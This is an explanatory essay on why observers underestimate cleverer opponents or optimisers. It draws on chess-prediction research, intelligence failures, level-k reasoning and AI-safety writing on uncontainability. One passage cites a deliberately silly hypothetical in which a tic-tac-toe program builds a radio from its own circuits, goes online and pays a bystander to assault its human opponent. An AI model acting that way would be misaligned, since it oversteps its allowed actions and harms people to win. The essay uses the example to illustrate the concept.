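# Underestimating the intelligence and creativity of an adversary or designer

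## What the error is

Underestimating the intelligence or creativity of an adversary or designer is a mistake people make when they reason about what another person or a process can find. Someone asks what an opponent might do, or how an intricate object could have come about. He searches his own ideas, finds no answer, and concludes that none exists. The error is in this last step, where he treats the limits of his own search as limits on what the opponent could do or how the object could have arisen.

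That inference is sometimes sound. An adult who knows tic-tac-toe has in effect seen every line of play, so if he can find no winning move for his opponent, none exists. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, uses the game as an example of a setting that a player can explore completely. Most settings that matter are too large for that. In a 1987 essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a Person Cannot Draw Up a List of Things* (2020), Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, said that however rigorous his analysis, a person cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". He called this an impossibility theorem and used it to defend war games, in which other players make moves that the first would have missed. It also explains why the error is hard to notice while making it. A list of an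 enemy's options looks complete to whoever wrote it because the missing options are the ones he did not think of.

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into the same limit early in his career. His story "Bookworm, Run!" was about a chimpanzee with artificially raised intelligence, and he thought the important sequel would be about the first human with amplified intelligence. He tried a story along those lines and sent it to the magazine editor John Campbell. Vinge recalled in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* that Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

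Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) calls this silly, and points out that Campbell had published stories about space travel decades before NASA and about atomic bombs before 1945. That is a fair reply as far as outcomes go. A writer can say that a rocket lands on the Moon without knowing how to build one, and can say that the amplified man wins his war. But to show the man choosing how to win it, the author has to think of the choice himself. He does have months to work out what his character thinks of in a minute, so Campbell's "neither can anyone else" is probably too strong. Later writers use the name Vinge's principle for the more general point that nobody can predict exactly what a more capable agent will do in a complicated domain. An author who ignores it will give his genius the best ideas he has and present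 them as the best there are. A military planner makes the same error when he assumes that the best plan he can think of is the best one available to his enemy.

### Optimisers and observers

Here, an optimiser is any process that searches among options and keeps those that score best on some measure, such as a burglar or a chess program. The observer is whoever tries to predict an optimiser's choices or explain its products. The search space is the set of all options open to the optimiser. For the burglar, it includes every way into the building, even those the architect never thought of as entrances. The observer also searches, and covers some part of that space.

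How strongly an observer's failure to imagine an option counts as evidence against it depends on how likely he was to notice it if it existed. Suppose the option has a 50% chance of existing, and he would notice it with probability *q* if it did. Looking and finding nothing multiplies the odds that it exists by 1 − *q*. If *q* is 0.9, the probability falls from 50% to about 9%, and he can reasonably stop worrying. If *q* is 0.1, it falls only to about 47%, so he has learned almost nothing. The error is to reason as though *q* were high when it is low, and the observer can't tell which it is from his feeling of having looked hard.

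How much an observer can foresee also varies by domain. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) gives the example of a novice playing a strong chess program. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but he knows it will not reach out and upset the board. Yudkowsky notes that a program less competent than people overall can still surprise them if it searches a region of possibilities that they handle badly.

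Natural selection counts as an optimiser although it has no mind. Read the Sequences' *An Alien God*, an essay on what evolution can and cannot produce, gives the example of a rattlesnake's rattle. Snakes whose genes give them slightly better rattles survive a little more often, perhaps because predators are wary of the noise, so those genes become more common in the next generation. The options here are the variants that mutation produces, and the measure is how many copies of a gene reach the next generation, though nobody compares the options. Which mutations last is not random, even though mutation itself is, and over a few million years that is enough to build a working rattle.

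"Search" is a loose word for this, since natural selection cannot look ahead or save an idea for later. But the observer is in much the same position as he would be with a clever opponent, because over a very long time evolution has produced an enormous number of variants that he has never considered, and the ones that worked are still around. He should expect a different kind of solution from the kind an opponent would devise, which people find hard to remember. *Evolution as Alien God* observes that people who can recite "evolution has no mind" still picture something like a helpful spirit that works to improve the species.

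### Two forms of the error

The error takes one of two forms, depending on whether the optimiser has already acted. Before it acts, the observer lists what an adversary could do, prepares for the items on the list and treats everything else as impossible. Schneier's law, a codebreaking proverb about this error, is that anyone can invent a cipher that he himself cannot break.

When an observer makes this error in explaining something that already exists, he denies that the process in question could have made it, or that a part he does not understand has any function. *Reflections on Dawkins' The Blind Watchmaker* recounts that the biologist Richard Dawkins called one version the "argument from personal incredulity" and attributed it to the bishop Hugh Montefiore. This version holds that present species could not possibly have come from vastly simpler forms of life. The essay is critical of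 Dawkins, but it also counts this argument among the weak ones. Orgel's second rule, that evolution is cleverer than you are, warns biologists against the same habit.

A thought experiment shows how much an observer can get right without knowing what an object is for. In Yudkowsky's *Recognizing Intelligence* (2008), an explorer lands on an alien planet and discovers a gleaming machine. He has no idea of its purpose. He does see that large electric currents run through its cables, and that the cables consist of a flexible superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance. Dozens of gears turn, perfectly meshed. Most random shapes turning against one another would jam or fly apart, so whatever produced these gears had solved the problem of passing mechanical force from one place to another. Hard metal pipes would tell him something similar, since a job that goes on for a long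 time needs parts that keep their shape. The explorer can recognise solutions to these smaller problems while the large one stays dark to him. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, gave a reason to expect such overlap: all problem-solvers face limits of space, time and materials. (He used it to argue that aliens will think as we do, and said himself that his arguments for that were very weak.)

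The explorer's inference assumes, as Yudkowsky makes explicit, that the aliens' goals have some order. If those goals changed at random from one moment to the next, durable metal would serve no purpose, and the explorer would have no more reason to call this object a machine than to call a rainstorm one.

Two objections from readers of the post seem worth keeping. One reader pointed out that a bomb is a machine whose function is to fly apart, so praising gears for holding together already involves a guess about their purpose. I think this objection holds for some parts but not others. Force and current are useful for so many purposes that the guess is safe for parts that supply them, but the explorer could not guess as safely about every component. A commenter on a later repost, *Seq Rerun Recognizing Intelligence*, suggested that alien "bees" might assemble the gears by instinct, as ours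 build hives. This is a reason to avoid the word "intelligence", but the explorer can still infer an optimiser, because something must have shaped the bees. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and advanced AI, argues more generally that tracing a chain of designers far enough back will almost certainly lead to natural selection, the only known natural mechanism that produces functional complexity.

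Suppose the explorer finds a grey block between the pipes and the cables. If he decides it is ballast because he can think of no use for it, he commits the second form of the error. It may be ballast, but his failure to think of a use is weak evidence for that, and the skill evident in everything around the block gives him reason to doubt it.

### Three other ways to be surprised

An observer may be surprised because he underestimated his opponent's search for options, but surprise can have other causes. He may have known what the opponent could do but been wrong about the opponent's goals or resources, or he may have been told what was coming and been surprised anyway. One way to separate these cases is to ask what missing information would have prevented the surprise. The observer underestimated the opponent's search only if he needed someone to name the option.

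People often describe the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a failure of imagination, which makes them a useful test. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, the chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report on why the American government did not anticipate the attacks, lists failures of policy, capabilities and management as well as imagination. It says the attackers' method was "imaginable, and imagined". In August 1999 the Federal Aviation Administration's intelligence office wrote a paper on hijacking by Bin Ladin's group that named a "suicide hijacking operation" among its main scenarios. The analysts judged it unlikely because it offered no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners, above all the cleric Omar Abdel Rahman. They had thought of the method but were wrong about the attackers' aims.

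The same chapter contains something close to a mistake about resources. A 1995 national intelligence estimate identified "transient groupings of individuals" without strong organisation as the greatest terrorist danger, which the Commission considers an excellent summary of what was then known. In 1996 and 1997 the intelligence agencies learned that Bin Ladin headed his own group, which had operational commanders and chose its own targets. The 1997 update did not discuss this or mention al Qaeda by name. A reader of the update could have known every method of attack and still misjudged the people able to use them.

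Stalin in 1941 is the standard case of a leader neglecting warnings. According to the publisher's summary of Betts's *Surprise Attack* (1982), he had ample warning of German plans against Russia but believed he could avert an attack by avoiding defensive measures that might seem provocative. Thinking more imaginatively about what the German army could do would not have helped him much.

Real cases seldom fit one category. The Navy Department's war warning of 27 November 1941, shortly before Pearl Harbor, listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula or possibly Borneo as the expected target of an amphibious expedition, but not Hawaii (the text is in OLLI Mason's *Pearl Harbor Warnings*). Underestimating Japan does not fully explain the omission. American intelligence could read secret Japanese codes, and Wohlstetter showed in *Pearl Harbor* (1962) that relevant information was scattered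 among several agencies, where some was lost among signals pointing elsewhere and some was held back for secrecy. In his foreword to her book, much of which is reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), Schelling names some fifteen ingredients of a government's surprise, from an alarm that has gone off so often that somebody disconnected it to plain bad luck. Only two of them, contingencies that occur to no one and real innovation by the enemy, belong to the error as defined here.

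Schelling also described cases where someone thinks of an option but drops it because he has not considered it enough to find it plausible. This is probably more common than never thinking of the option at all. Planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. A contingency they have not seriously considered looks strange to them, so they assume it is improbable and feel free to ignore it. Something similar happened at the North American Aerospace Defense Command before 2001. Staff preparing an exercise proposed a scenario in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashes into the Pentagon. The planners set the idea aside, partly because it would distract from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea, and partly because they thought it too unrealistic.

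### How often, and at what price

How much this should change a person's judgement depends on how often people make the error, and on when crediting an opponent or designer with more cleverness makes that judgement better or worse.

Famous disasters alone can't show how often the error occurs. When an observer searches, finds nothing and is right, nobody holds an inquiry or writes a book about it, so the published cases heavily overrepresent failures. Hindsight also makes each failure look more avoidable than it was because, as Wohlstetter put it, a signal is always crystal clear after the event. Estimating the frequency requires settings in which somebody has also counted the correct dismissals.

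*Strong uncontainability*, which discusses agents that know things the observer does not, gives several reasonable arguments on each side of the other question. People in the tenth century could not have put limits on what people in the twentieth would achieve, even though both were human, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the rules that matter. But some rules are known very well. The example given is chemistry, whose laws let an observer who knows them rule out certain feats, however clever the agent is.

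Assuming more cleverness also has drawbacks. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House before 2001, told the 9/11 Commission that a warning of suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of threat reports. An analyst who assumes the enemy could use every conceivable trick has no reason to guard one target rather than another. An explorer who believes the grey block has a hidden function, whatever his tests show, will never find out that it was ballast.

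## Why a more capable searcher's choices cannot be listed in advance

An observer can sometimes know that his list of an opponent's options has gaps, even though he can't see what is missing. If the opponent regularly beats him at a task, under the same rules and with the same time to think, the opponent must be making choices that he would not have made. This limits how well he can predict those choices, and chess is the usual example.

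### Vinge's principle

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5 in 1997, according to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*. A club player could not have predicted Deep Blue's exact move in every position. If he could, he would be able to play as well as Deep Blue by making the move he predicted at each turn, but Kasparov would easily beat a club player.

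This proof is the basis of the principle named after Vinge, which Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts to domains too complicated for perfect play. The principle implies that Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they made it a better player than themselves. It also implies that a program that designs another program has to approve its successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

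People have done something like the step where the club player copies the predicted moves. *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* (Regan, 2012) describes a competitor who played nine games at the 2010 Chess Olympiad. Another man later confessed to cheating on most of the moves in four of them. Regan, a computer scientist, estimates a player's rating from the quality of his moves instead of his results. His estimate for the 71 moves in question was 3240, well above the 2983 that Magnus Carlsen reached at a London tournament in 2011. For the same competitor's other five games, it was 2547. The proof requires only that someone who knows a strong program's moves can play as well as the program for as long as he knows them.

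A reader of the Arbital page objected that a person could carry out all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict its moves exactly. This is true given an absurd amount of time, but the person could then also play as well as Deep Blue, at the same slow pace. The principle therefore has to compare what two searchers can do with the time and tools they have, and Arbital's wording allows for this by ruling out "machine aid". An observer with years to prepare may thus out-search a cleverer opponent who has an afternoon.

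The proof shows that the club player must fail to predict some of Deep Blue's moves, but not how many. He might guess most of them and lose because of the few he gets wrong. Regan points out that one blunder in 200 moves can ruin a tournament for a player who is reliable 99.5% of the time.

Anyone who knows the rules of chess can list all the legal moves in a position, so the proof does not show that Deep Blue's move is missing from every list the observer could write. White has only 20 legal moves at the start of a game. But that list does not help the observer prepare a defence, which requires either a list short enough to prepare for or a list of whole plans. Plans multiply quickly, since there are already 400 ways for the two sides to play their first moves.

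### A random player with the same forecast

An observer who can't predict a strong chess player's moves can still expect him to win. In *Belief in Intelligence* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky compares Kasparov with a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G", and says he is too weak a player to tell their moves apart. Asked to guess what either man would play, he can only name the move he thinks best, so his guess is the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is better consists of predicting that Kasparov will win when they play each other.

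The essay compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger doesn't know which way the car will turn at any junction, but he is confident that it will reach the airport. He would be equally confident if the friend lived somewhere else and had to take an entirely different route. His confidence depends on knowing that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city. If he is wrong about any of these, his forecast fails even if the friend is clever.

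Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives that name to being unsure of a capable agent's next action but fairly sure of the result. As an observer comes to think more highly of a chess program, he becomes surer that it will win and less sure of its next move.

A thought experiment by Yudkowsky separates predicting an opponent's moves from predicting who will win. A person playing chess against Deep Blue writes down a probability for each of its legal moves before every turn it takes. If he knows nothing about which move it will choose, he can give 20 legal moves 5% each and still be well calibrated, because the moves he calls 5% likely happen 5% of the time. Then RandomBlue replaces Deep Blue and picks its moves at random, using the probabilities he wrote down for Deep Blue. His forecast for the next move is therefore the same for both opponents, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a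 decent chance against RandomBlue.

An observer can forecast the same moves for Deep Blue and RandomBlue and still expect opposite results. Suppose a position offers one winning move and one losing move, and the observer can't tell which is which. He gives each move a 50% chance of being played, whichever player is choosing. Deep Blue can tell which move wins, so it always wins, while RandomBlue in effect tosses a coin and wins half the time. If a game contains ten such choices and one mistake loses it, RandomBlue makes all ten correctly in about one game in 1,000.

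If the observer has time to work out which move wins, he will put 100% on Deep Blue playing it. RandomBlue, which draws its moves from his forecast, will then play it too, and the difference between the two players disappears. An observer with unlimited computing power could multiply his forecasts through every possible sequence of moves, so equal forecasts for the moves would force equal forecasts for the result. A real observer doesn't do this. He bases his belief about the result on Deep Blue's record and on knowing that it plays to win, and he can't work backwards from that belief to the right move.

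RandomBlue would never make a move that the observer can see is dreadful, because he would have given it a probability of zero. But a weak player gives sizable probabilities to many losing moves because he doesn't know that they lose, and picking moves at random with those probabilities is enough to make RandomBlue lose. It would play far better using Kasparov's forecasts, and perfectly using a perfect player's. So the gap in strength between Deep Blue and RandomBlue reflects how much the observer doesn't know about chess.

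### Three calculations

Suppose a problem has 1,000 possible solutions and an observer lists 20 of them without any insight into which are good. He will miss the best solution 98% of the time. Even if he can correctly narrow the field to 100 candidates before picking his 20, he will still miss it 80% of the time.

His list won't look bad to him, however. The best of 20 random picks from 1,000 ranks about 48th on average (1,001/21), which is in the top 5%. Missing the best solution matters little if the top 50 are about equally good, but it matters a great deal if one of them ends the game immediately. People also tend to give too little weight to what their list leaves out.

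In the second illustration, the observer has enough insight that his shortlist includes a strong player's next move 80% of the time. If his successes are independent, the chance that he lists ten moves in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. For 40 moves it is about one in 7,500. Independence is doubtful, though, because a player following a plan that the observer hasn't seen will probably surprise him several times in a row. If surprises cluster this way, his chance of getting through a given ten moves without one is higher than 11%.

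The third illustration concerns what to think once the surprise has come. An odd-looking move has, in the observer's judgement, a 5% chance of being good. He believes that a strong player would play it half the time if it is good and 1% of the time if it is bad. Then the strong player plays it. The chance that it is good becomes

0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.025 / 0.0345,

which is about 72%. The bottom of that fraction is also the observer's forecast, made beforehand, that the strong player would choose the move: about 3.5%. RandomBlue would therefore choose it 3.5% of the time too, but it would do so equally often whether the move was good or bad. Seeing RandomBlue play it leaves the chance at 5%.

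The same surprise should therefore worry the observer in one case and encourage him in the other. His answer depends heavily on how rarely he thinks the strong player blunders. If the player would choose the move 5% of the time when it is bad, instead of 1%, the 72% probability that the move is good falls to about 34%. AlphaGo's famous move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked odd but turned out to be good. In 2003 the chess program Deep Junior sacrificed a bishop in a game against Kasparov in New York, though people had once thought a program could never give up a piece without an immediate gain.

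Under a definition from the psychology of creativity that fits moves like these, an outcome is creative if it is useful and seemed implausible beforehand. The formula is *c* = *u* × *l*, where *c* is creativity, *u* is how useful the idea proves to be, and *l* is how much people learn when they find out, measured by how far their beliefs shift. If an idea can only work or fail, and it works, *l* is the logarithm of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability they had given to its working. People therefore learn about 58 times as much from the success of an idea they rated at 5% as from one they rated at 95%. RandomBlue's odd moves are also implausible, but most are useless and therefore not creative.

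*Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) includes a computer-generated puzzle in which White gives a check that leaves both his rooks undefended. Black takes one, and White replies with a quiet queen move into the corner that lets Black take the other. With both rooks gone, White's queen and bishop have an attack that Black can't stop.

This definition makes surprise part of what "creative" means, so a creative opponent is bound to surprise the observer. The observer therefore can't use the definition to work out how often real opponents are creative.

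### Rules the observer does not know

In chess the observer knows what the pieces can do, but outside games he often lacks even that kind of knowledge. A domain is rich if it is too large and irregular for him to search fully and its known rules do not firmly exclude the outcomes in question. The explainer *What is Vinge's principle?* requires only one of these two conditions, so it counts chess as rich because of its size alone, and geopolitics as rich because nobody can put firm bounds on what is achievable there. It also suggests that a domain must be rich if people keep discovering better strategies in it. A long spell without discoveries doesn't show that a domain isn't rich, since people may have stopped looking rather than found everything.

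A simple game stays simple only if the players can't act outside it. A chess player in a room with his opponent can bribe him with candy, drug him, or switch pieces while the opponent looks away. The novice who was sure that a chess program would not upset the board was relying on the program's lack of arms. Even tic-tac-toe can be played from outside the game. In a deliberately silly example from Arbital, a program reaches the Internet by making its own circuits act as a radio, then offers a bystander $20,000 to punch the human player in the face.

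Richness alone doesn't stop an observer from recognising a good plan when he sees one. In cases of strong uncontainability, the agent uses facts that the observer lacks, so its plan would not look workable to him even if someone showed it to him in advance. The standard example is a person from the tenth or eleventh century who wonders how people a thousand years later will cool their houses. He understands the problem and has sensible ideas, such as building where the weather is cooler or leading water from the stream through the living room. But if someone handed him an accurate drawing of an air conditioner, he would have no reason to pick it out as the answer, because he does not know how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure, or that electricity can drive a compressor.

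In the first illustration, the observer could have improved his chances by writing down more of the 1,000 options. Here a longer list would not help, because even if he wrote down all 1,000, he would cross off the air conditioner as a meaningless arrangement of pipes.

It is hard to say how often people today are in the medieval observer's position. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, argued that the human mind probably has permanent blind spots. His statistical argument is that, of the billions of species that have lived on Earth, every one except ours was unable to grasp some part of the science we have now, so a simple rule for extrapolating from past cases implies that we very likely have such gaps too. Wolpert himself calls the argument crude. Its weak point is that humans are not a random draw from those species, because we are the one species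 that produced the science he uses as the measure.

He also has a biological argument. Brains consume a lot of energy, so natural selection should have given people only about as much intelligence as their ancestors needed to survive. This makes gaps in human understanding plausible, but strong uncontainability requires more. A truth that no human can grasp matters to an observer only if some opponent can grasp it and use it against him. The medieval observer had no such permanent limit, since a patient teacher could have explained the air conditioner to him. Physical limits also apply to every strategy, including those the observer would not understand.

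### How much of a strong player's game can be predicted

Vinge's principle fails where the observer can already play perfectly, as in tic-tac-toe. The proof doesn't apply there, because copying the opponent's moves would not make the observer a better player. He still can't always predict which of several equally good squares the opponent will take, but the choice doesn't affect the result.

In richer games, the principle rules out exact prediction but allows any amount of partial prediction. Habits make some moves predictable, so elite players study their opponents' favourite openings before a game. Against a program that always gives the same reply in the same position, a player could in principle memorise a complete winning game and predict every move in it without getting better at chess in general.

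Moves can be partly predicted, and several groups of researchers have measured how often a model's first guess matches the move played in a real game. Much of this work uses Maia, a family of chess programs that learn to play as people do instead of as well as possible. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia in nine versions trained on online games, one for each band of player ratings from 1100 to 1900, and compared Maia's choices with those of two much stronger programs, Stockfish and Leela. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine versions with a single model. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, which has the highest accuracy yet reported on human moves. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) tested Maia-2 on 16 great players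 of the past century, including Capablanca, Fischer and Kasparov.

| Who guesses | Whose moves | Right first time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | Online blitz players | 57.1% | Monroe and colleagues |
| Maia-2 | Strongest of three groups of online players | 53.9% | Tang and colleagues |
| Stockfish | The same group | 44.6% | Tang and colleagues |
| Maia-2 | 16 great players | 45.0% | Sogliuzzo and colleagues |
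| Maia (1100 version) | Stockfish | 42% | McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg |
| Maia (1900 version) | Stockfish | 46% | McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg |
| Maia (1900 version) | Leela | 63% | McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg |
| Stockfish | Leela | 47% | McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg |

These rates are far above chance. A model of ordinary amateur play picks the same move as Stockfish, a program no human can beat, in more than four positions out of ten. A superior chess player's moves are therefore partly predictable, and it is a mistake to read Vinge's principle as saying otherwise.

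The rates are still too low to predict a game move by move. If Maia-3's successes were independent, it would guess ten moves in a row correctly about 0.4% of the time. A shortlist of several moves would include the actual move more often than a single guess would match it, but the observer would then have to prepare for every move on the list.

Superior search also doesn't explain every failure to predict a stronger player's move. Stockfish and Leela are both far stronger than Maia, yet they choose the same move only 47% of the time, hardly more often than Stockfish and the 1900 version of Maia do. Many positions have more than one good move. Maia agrees more often with Leela than with Stockfish, perhaps partly because McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia on Leela's neural network. The positions in these comparisons also came from amateur games, so they differ from those that would arise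 in games between two strong programs.

Matching a program's moves can also be misleading evidence of cheating. Regan took up computer chess in 2006, when the manager of one world championship contender produced statistics suggesting that the other, Vladimir Kramnik, had used a computer. In the game that Regan was able to reproduce, Kramnik's moves matched the program Fritz 9 on 29 of the last 32 turns. But 21 of the 32 moves were forced, and five were choices between equally good moves. Of the other six, four matched the program and two were clear mistakes, which Regan judged no different from chance. He therefore estimates the probability of each possible move from the player's rating and how the move compares with the alternatives, then checks whether the player matched the program more often than predicted. For the 71 moves in the Olympiad case, the model predicted that the competitor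 would find the program's first choice unaided about 60% of the time, give or take 11 points, but his moves matched it 71.8% of the time.

The measurements also show that players do not always become harder to predict as they become stronger, which contradicts a natural reading of Vinge's principle. Maia-2 was right about 51.7% of the time for the weakest of its three groups of online players, 54.2% for the middle group and 53.9% for the strongest. Stockfish's predictions are also about five percentage points more accurate for players rated 1900 than for players rated 1100. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's explanation is that good moves are easier to predict. A position has many bad moves and often only one or two good ones, so a player who stops blundering becomes more predictable to an observer who can spot the good moves. Vinge's principle applies to the good moves that the observer can't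 spot.

The 45% for the great players fits this picture but doesn't establish it. They were stronger than the online players, and Maia-2 predicted their moves less accurately. But they also played at a different pace and in different decades, and Maia-2 was trained on online games, so the drop may have little to do with strength. Kasparov's figure was 45.2%, almost exactly the average.

Two further results suggest that an observer may not predict better by thinking harder. Sogliuzzo and colleagues adjusted Maia-2 to each great player using that player's games, and average accuracy rose by only half a percentage point. They then had the model look ahead at possible continuations before choosing, as strong programs do, and accuracy fell to 26.3%. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had also found that looking ahead made Maia worse at guessing human moves. A forecaster who improves his own chess gets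 closer to the best move, which is not always the move the player will make.

### Recognising a move one could not have found

Vinge's principle is about finding and predicting. Judging a move that somebody else has found is often much easier. Few players would come up with the puzzle in which White gives away both rooks, but a reader who has the solution can play through Black's replies and check that it works. So "he could not have thought of it" and "he could not have understood it" are separate claims, and treating them as the same causes a good deal of confusion.

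An observer can check a choice more easily when its benefit appears soon. If a chess sacrifice forces checkmate in four moves, he can follow it to the end. If it leads to slightly better pawns 30 moves later, he may play through the moves several times and still not see what White gained. The medieval observer can't check the air conditioner from the drawing, but he could easily check it by running it in his house for an afternoon. Seeing it work would be enough for him to correct his list, even though he wouldn't know why it works.

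Checking is more useful for explaining an object than for stopping an adversary. The explorer with the grey block can test it for as long as he likes, but a general doesn't have the enemy's plan to examine. He might see the danger immediately if someone showed him the plan, but someone on his own side has to think of it first. Schelling argued for war games for this reason.

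## How people judge the thinking and skill of others

A general who does not know the enemy's plan must guess how the enemy thinks, and he knows his own mind best. According to psychologists, people making such guesses start from how things look to them, adjust for the differences they can think of, and often stop adjusting too early.

### Starting from one's own view

Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004), in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, tested this account with a cola tasting outside a university dining hall. They gave 61 students a cup of Coke and a cup of Pepsi and told them which was which. About four in five students said they could taste the difference. The researchers then asked what percentage of people who had not been told would identify the drinks correctly. In an earlier test, 50% of such people had done so, which is no better than guessing. Students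 with no incentive estimated 64.8% on average. Those who could win a $50 gift certificate for the most accurate estimate averaged 54.4%, which was not reliably different from the actual 50%.

The students knew that other tasters would lack the labels and lowered their estimates to allow for this, but without a prize they didn't lower them enough. Time also made a difference in another of the experiments. Students read, for example, that a man named Tom had either loved or hated a comedian, then heard him leave a friend a message about how hilarious the comedian was. They had to say whether the friend, who didn't know Tom's opinion, would take the message as sarcastic. Students with three seconds to answer expected sarcasm 66% of the time after negative stories and 28% of the time after positive ones. For students who could take their time, the figures were 50% and 45%, a gap small enough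 to be chance, so the bias is not inevitable.

People seem to stop adjusting at the first estimate they find plausible. Epley and colleagues asked some students for the range of plausible answers to a similar question, and others for a single answer. When the background story made a message sarcastic, students thought it plausible that 59% to 73% of readers would take it as sincere, and the single answers averaged 61%. When the story made it sincere, the range was 64% to 78%, and the single answers averaged 78%. Both averages were at or near the end of the range closest to the students' own reading.

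An observer listing an opponent's options may do much the same. He starts with his own ideas, adds a few because the opponent is clever, and stops when the list looks reasonable. This goes beyond the experiments, in which the students mostly knew more than the people they were judging and so credited them with too much knowledge. An observer facing someone better at finding options knows less than the person he is judging, so starting from his own view should lead him to credit the opponent with too little.

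In one of the experiments, some people did start from having found nothing. Students listened to part of a Queen song played backwards. Of those who knew to listen for "It's fun to smoke marijuana", 88% heard it, while none of the others did. The researchers then told everyone about the phrase and asked how many of 100 students with no such hint would hear it. Those who had heard nothing on their own estimated 16% on average if they were nodding at the time and 28% if they were shaking their heads (nodding makes people readier to accept an idea). Those who had known what to listen for estimated 55% and 44%. The low estimates fit the account, since these students began from "nobody will hear it", but they were still too high, as nobody in the group had heard the phrase. Learning that some people report hearing it was apparently enough to make them overestimate.

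Epley and colleagues expect people to rely less on their own view when judging close friends, whom they know well, or groups that seem too different for that view to be relevant. People apparently don't always see foreign opponents as that different, since intelligence analysts have a term, "mirror-imaging", for assuming that a foreign opponent reasons and chooses as one would.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

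A simple game measures how far people expect others to reason. Everyone in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. But if the others work this out too and all guess 33, the best guess is 22, and if they all guess 22, it is 15. After *k* steps the guess is 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which falls below 1 at the tenth step. The guesses settle only at 0, where nobody can do better by changing only their own number.

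Real players rarely all guess 0. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) studied the game experimentally and helped establish level-k reasoning, a model in which each player assumes that others think one step less far than he does. A level-0 player picks at random or follows some obvious rule. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and guesses 33, a level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22, and so on.

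No player in this model can assume that the others reason as far as he does. Suppose a player settles on 22 because he expects the others to guess 33. If he decides that they are as thorough as he is, he should expect them to guess 22 and so guess 15 himself. But he has then reasoned one step further than the people he imagines, just as before. The proof of Vinge's principle has a similar structure, in that someone who could work through a deeper player's reasoning would become as deep a player by doing so. A player can assume that everyone reasons as he does and still have no reason to change his guess only if that guess is 0.

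This assumption is part of the model's definition, so a guess of 22 is weak evidence about what a player thinks of other people, since he may have stopped reasoning at that point because he was bored.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model*, dropped the odd assumption that everyone else takes the same number of steps. In their model, a player who takes *k* steps expects the others to be a mixture of people who take anywhere from none to *k* − 1, so he still assumes that nobody thinks as far as he does. They found that an average of between one and two steps explained the results of nearly 100 games, and they suggested using 1.5 for predicting other games. If the number of steps follows a Poisson distribution with that average, as they assume, about 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two, 13% take three and 7% take more.

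The mixture matters a good deal in the guessing game. Players who take no steps keep the expected average high, so further thought lowers the guess much less than in the simple model:

| Steps taken | Guess if all others are one step behind | Guess if the others are a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 22 | 27 |
| 3 | 15 | 24 |
| 4 | 10 | 23 |

Researchers disagree somewhat about how many people are at each level. Stewart, Gächter and colleagues (2015), in *Eye Movements in Strategic Choice*, summarise the experiments of Nagel and others as showing few players at level 0 (fewer than the 22% above), most at level 1 and some at level 2. Players beyond level 3 are rare in every account.

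There is some direct evidence that people expect a mixture of skill in others. In *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions* (Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona, 2017), one group of participants played games and another group predicted what the first had done. The predictors often expected a handful of naive players, along with others who would choose the best response to naive play.

It is less certain that players actually go through these steps. A level-2 player in a two-person game should look at his opponent's payoffs, work out what the opponent will do, and then look at his own. Stewart and colleagues tracked the eyes of 54 students in such games. The students took longer when the payoffs were closely balanced, and as they neared a decision they looked more and more at the payoffs of the option they would choose. People behave this way when they gradually gather evidence for one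 option over another, as they do when choosing between gambles. The level-k and cognitive hierarchy models fitted the students' choices well but not their eye movements, so a player whose choice fits two steps of reasoning may not have reasoned that way.

### Shallow thinking or a low opinion of the others

A player who guesses 22 may be able to reason much further than that guess suggests. If people are distributed as Camerer and colleagues suggest, the average guess will be about 33.5 and the winning number about 22. Even someone who could reason indefinitely would guess 22 if they knew this, and a game theorist who guessed 0 would lose because he had overestimated how far the others would reason. *Assessing Actual Strategic Behavior to Construct a Measure of Strategic Ability* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Mattiassi, 2019) applies this point in a test of strategic skill that scores each guess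 according to what the other test-takers chose. The test also asks for separate guesses against everyone, against people who had done well on reasoning questions, and against an automaton that always plays to win.

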